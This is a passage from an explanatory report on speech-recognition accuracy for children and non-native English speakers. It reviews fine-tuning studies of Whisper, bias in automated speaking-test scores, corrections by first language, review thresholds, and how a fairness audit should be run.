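The fall from 73.7% to 2.9% may have come more from fixing a fault that the British recordings triggered in Whisper than from teaching the model about children's voices. A version of wav2vec 2.0 that had learned to transcribe only from adult audiobooks already had a WER of 8.6% on the same recordings. Three smaller Whisper models had WERs of 100% or more, so they were probably inserting many extra words.

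Recognition got worse on CMU Kids, which was in neither training set. Jain and colleagues suspect that noisy recordings are the cause, but a school that buys a fine-tuned recogniser will also be using it on children who were not in the training data.

Jain, Barcovschi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring native and non-native English child speech recognition with whisper*, extended the work to children speaking English as a second language. Holmes (2025), in *How Speech Recognition Systems Struggle with Children's Voices*, lists the results. The WER fell from 78% to 31% for German children, from 35% to 4% for Italian children, from 30% to 7% for Swedish children and from 29% to 14% for Chinese children. The model's training data included a sample of each of these collections, though only about a tenth. It also included CMU Kids this time, and the WER there fell from 7% to 2%. (The starting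 figure differs from the one in the table, so the two studies probably prepared the recordings differently.)

### Why the gains shrink elsewhere

The Learning Agency's *Finetuning ASR Models for Child Voices* explains why a fine-tuned model's results on its training collection are too optimistic. The model also learns the collection's background noise, topics and transcription rules. If the transcribers always wrote "going to" for "gonna", the model will learn to do the same, and its WER on that collection will fall even if it recognises children's speech no better.

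The same effect can raise the WER on other recordings. In *When Does Fine-Tuning Hurt?* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen3-ASR on six hours of scripted Cantonese made it less accurate on Cantonese conversation, partly because the model adopted the training collection's way of writing a word. Fine-tuning helped most where a recogniser was inaccurate to begin with. Whisper-small's character error rate on Cantonese conversation fell from 62.7% to 28.5%, while Whisper-large-v2's on Mandarin, which it already transcribed well, rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. CMU Kids fits this pattern, since it was the children's collection on which Whisper was most accurate before fine-tuning.

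A large model can also need more recordings than a developer has. *Adapting Whisper for Lightweight and Efficient Automatic Speech Recognition of Children* (2025) reports that adaptation cut the WER of the smallest Whisper model by 55% and that of a model several times larger by 36%, but made the largest models worse.

Untranscribed recordings can make up for some of the shortage. *Gumbel-BEARD* (2026) adapted Whisper-small to children's voices with 208 hours of untranscribed MyST speech, then fine-tuned it on transcribed speech from a second collection. The WER on that second collection was 11.15%, almost the same as the 11.06% achieved when the untranscribed speech also came from it. A testing company could therefore collect much less speech of its own, but it would still have to transcribe some of its candidates' answers. Error rates also remained highest for the youngest children, with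 a WER of 17.8% at ages 4 to 7 compared with 8.7% at ages 11 to 15.

### Who benefits from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can lower the overall word error rate (WER) while raising it for one group of speakers. *Proficiency-Aware Adaptation and Data Augmentation for Robust L2 ASR* fine-tuned Whisper-small on answers from Speak & Improve, and overall WER fell from 10.2% to 9.2%. For speakers at A2, the lowest level in the data, it rose from nearly 17% to about 20%. These speakers had produced only 2.7% of the words.

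Much of the damage came from added words. In one set of A2 recordings, the fine-tuned model inserted 295 words that the speakers never said, and 224 of them were "and". It had probably learned to insert a filler wherever a speaker hesitated. A grader that rewards linking words would give these learners credit for the inserted ones.

Two changes to the training reversed the harm. The first had the model predict each speaker's CEFR level as well as the words, to teach it how speech differs between levels. The second added copies of the A2 recordings with brief stretches and narrow frequency bands blanked out. Changing the recordings' speed is more common, but speed is itself a sign of proficiency. With both changes, the overall WER was 7.2%, and A2 speakers' WER was about 6 points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. Without data on the speakers' first languages, nobody can tell whether all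 L1 groups benefited equally.

The choice of training speech matters at least as much. When Patel and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper-small on speech from native Dutch adults, the WER for native adults' read speech fell from 17.1% to 7.8%, but the WER for non-native adults rose from 58.1% to 60.8%. In *Improving the Inclusivity of Dutch Speech Recognition by Fine-tuning Whisper*, Shekoufandeh, Boersma and van den Bosch (2025) trained on speech from the affected groups and reduced the WER by 81% for native children and 72% for non-native children. That still leaves 19 of every 100 original errors for native children and 28 for non-native children.

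Where recordings are scarce, developers can make artificial ones with a voice-cloning program, which takes a sample of a child's voice and generates new sentences in that voice. One earlier method needed a sample from every child who would use the recogniser and produced a separate model for each, which would be hard to manage in a test with a million candidates. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) instead clones the voices of children already in the training data, to improve recognition of children whose speech is not in it.

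Synthetic accents are a riskier substitute. *Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning* (2026) warns that simplified synthetic speech may miss the wide variation among people who share an accent label. A synthetic voice reading a clean script also lacks the false starts and unusual grammar that cause many errors on learners' speech. A company could use such recordings for training, but it should test the resulting recognizer on real candidates.

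### Correcting the grader or its scores

Kwako tried two ways to remove the differential item functioning (DIF) from the American pupils' speaking scores. The first, adversarial training, tries to make the grader ignore first language. The grader predicts both the score and the pupil's L1, and training minimises

loss = error in predicting the score − λ × error in predicting the L1

where λ sets the strength of the second term. Because of the minus sign, the grader is rewarded for being bad at guessing the L1. (Kwako included gender in the same way.)

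The DIF did not change significantly, apparently because there was little to remove. When Kwako had the model predict pupils' first languages from their transcripts, it predicted Spanish for nearly everyone, which was often right because slightly more than half the pupils spoke Spanish. Kwako suggests that a more balanced sample might reveal subtler differences, and that researchers should look for them among pupils of equal ability.

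Balanced training data would not be enough by itself. It left the gap between the groups unchanged in the earlier example of a grader that counts words. It helps only a grader that can allow for a group's typical errors, and such a grader has to use traces of the speaker's first language in the transcript. Adversarial training tries to prevent the grader from using those traces, so a developer has to know whether they are causing the bias or helping to correct it.

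Kwako's second method mixed the speaking score with the score to be expected from the pupil's reading, writing and listening:

final score = (1 − w) × automatic speaking score + w × expected score

The DIF fell steadily as w rose from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and it disappeared at 1, but at that value the pupil's speech no longer counts. A teenager who speaks well but reads badly might have a speaking score of 4 and an expected score of 2. With w at 0.5, the final score is 3, so the correction takes away a point that the pupil earned by speaking.

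A correction can also target groups directly. *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading* (2026) did this for a measure of English based on how people's eyes move as they read, which favoured speakers of languages close to English. The correction was

corrected score = score − (b₀ + b₁ × distance of the L1 from English)

with b₀ and b₁ estimated by comparing the eye-movement scores with an ordinary English test. It removed nearly all the bias relative to one such test, a vocabulary test called LexTALE. A speaking test could use the same arithmetic, but the correction is only as fair as the test it relies on.

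The main objection to correcting scores by first language is that it treats equal performances differently. Suppose speakers of one language score 0.3 points too low on average because of recognition errors, and the company adds 0.3 to all their scores. A candidate from this group who went to an English-speaking school, and whose every word was transcribed correctly, would get 3.3 for an answer that earns speakers of other languages 3.0. Another who lost a full point to recognition errors would get back only 0.3. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 also forbids employers from adjusting hiring test scores by national origin, and adjusting them by first language would come close to that.

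Defenders of score corrections can reply that uncorrected scores already treat equal performances differently, because the recogniser loses more of some people's words. That is a good reason to act, but a better transcript of each affected answer would help the people who were harmed, in proportion to what they lost. Kwako adds that nobody knows what caused the DIF in the American scores. If the human marks were right, changing them would make the test less fair. If the cause is known and irrelevant to speaking, as when a question requires arithmetic, the company can give that question less weight for everyone.

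### Sending doubtful answers to people

Human review avoids this objection, because an examiner judges the individual answer. The difficulty is choosing which answers to review. Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Utterance-Level Methods for Identifying Reliable ASR-Output for Child Speech*, caution that confidence scores may be unreliable when the speech is noisy or ambiguous, as children's often is. They tried other checks on transcripts of speech from native Dutch and English-speaking children. They accepted a transcript of reading aloud only if it matched the printed text exactly, and a transcript of conversation only if a language model flagged nothing odd in it. In the strictest version, two recognisers also had to produce identical words.

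The strictest version accepted between 21.0% and 55.9% of the utterances, depending on the language and task, and no more than 2.6% of the accepted utterances had errors. So people would still have to check roughly half to four-fifths of the material.

A looser check, which required only ordinary Whisper's transcript to match the text, was much less reliable. Of the Dutch transcripts it accepted, 19.3% were wrong. These wrong transcripts all matched the printed words, so the child must have said something else and Whisper wrote what the child should have read.

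These checks also reject correct transcripts of a child's mistakes. The Dutch children misread more than half of their utterances, and an accurate transcript of any of those would fail. In a language test, the same checks would send the weakest speakers to examiners even when the recogniser had made no errors. That costs money, but it does less harm than accepting a transcript that does not show the speaker's mistakes.

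Most proposals for adult tests use a single confidence threshold, but its effects can differ greatly between groups. In an invented example, the recogniser handles group B's accent badly. The threshold sends 10% of group A and 30% of group B to an examiner, who corrects every wrong mark in the answers reviewed.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong marks before review | 400 (5%) | 300 (15%) |
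| Answers reviewed | 800 (10%) | 600 (30%) |
| Wrong marks corrected | 240 | 180 |
| Wrong marks left | 160 (2%) | 120 (6%) |

If each review costs $5, the company spends $7,000, or 50 cents per candidate in group A and $1.50 in group B. This gives it a financial reason to lower the threshold, which would hurt group B most. If a review takes three days, almost a third of group B waits, compared with a tenth of group A, and some may miss an application deadline. The company could hold everyone's results for three days, which would be fairer but slower for most people.

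Review makes the marks fairer, since the difference between the two groups' rates of wrong marks shrinks from 10 percentage points to 4. But among candidates whose answers passed the threshold and so were not reviewed, 8.6% of group B still have a wrong mark, compared with 2.2% of group A.

With the same budget, the company could review the least confident 14% of each group, which would make delays equal and look more even-handed. But if examiners then corrected 288 wrong marks in group A and 112 in group B, 1.4% of group A and 9.4% of group B would keep a wrong mark, twice the gap left by the single threshold. A stricter threshold for group B would do more good. It would use first language to decide whose marks are reviewed, which is easier to defend than using it to change a score.

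Examiners can bring their own bias to the review, and they review group B's answers three times as often. They should listen to each recording and mark it before they see the automatic score. Mixing in randomly chosen answers, like those in Texas's routine checks, would stop examiners from assuming that every answer they get is bad. It would also uncover wrong marks that the system gave with high confidence.

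### What an audit should report

An audit should report the following figures for each large first-language group and each age band, along with the number of people each figure is based on.

| Figure | How to get it |
|---|---|
| WER, with substitutions, deletions and insertions shown separately | Compare the output with word-for-word human transcripts of randomly chosen answers |
| Blank and cut-off transcripts | Count them among all answers, and listen to a sample to separate silence from missed speech |
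| Score difference at equal ability | Match candidates on human marks, and again on their other language skills |
| Human overrides | Have examiners mark a random sample, and count how many scores rise and how many fall |
| Share reviewed and time to a result | Take these from the test's own records |

Patel and colleagues recommend reporting the median and spread of WER as well as the average. In their Dutch data, the median within a group was mostly below the average because a few utterances had extremely high error rates. One group could therefore need a better recogniser, while another with the same average needs a filter for unusable recordings.

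Overrides from appeals can't replace the random sample, since people appeal when a score looks too low. The direction of the changes also matters, because if examiners raise 5% of one group's scores and lower 5% of another's, the override rates are equal even though the automated scoring was biased against the first group and in favor of the second.

Small groups are the main obstacle. Kwako's 26.3% WER for older Vietnamese speakers came from 50 pupils, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 21.2% to 31.8%. That was enough to detect a large gap but would not have been enough for a gap of two or three points. For scores, if the comparison group is very large, the margin of error is roughly

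±1.96 / √n standard deviations

where n is the number of candidates in the smaller group. With 20 candidates, the margin is 0.44, so even strong DIF could go unnoticed. It takes about 133 to bring the margin down to 0.17, where moderate DIF begins, and about 270 to have a good chance of detecting DIF of that size. Matching candidates on ability usually narrows the margin somewhat.

Splitting ten first languages into four age bands makes 40 groups, and many would be too small to judge from a single year of data. A company can combine several years if it has not changed the software. Otherwise it should report that the group was too small to judge, as Uehara did, because failing to find a statistically significant difference in a tiny group is not evidence of fairness.

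Auditors can also test their audit by introducing a known bias. Labroo and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers deliberately built a first-language bias into a grader and checked that their method found it. An auditor could more simply, for example, subtract 0.2 standard deviations from one group's scores in a copy of the data. If the analysis doesn't detect the change, its failure to find bias in the real scores is very weak evidence that they are unbiased. The company would need to repeat the audit whenever it replaced the recogniser or retrained the grader, since either change can help one group and harm another.
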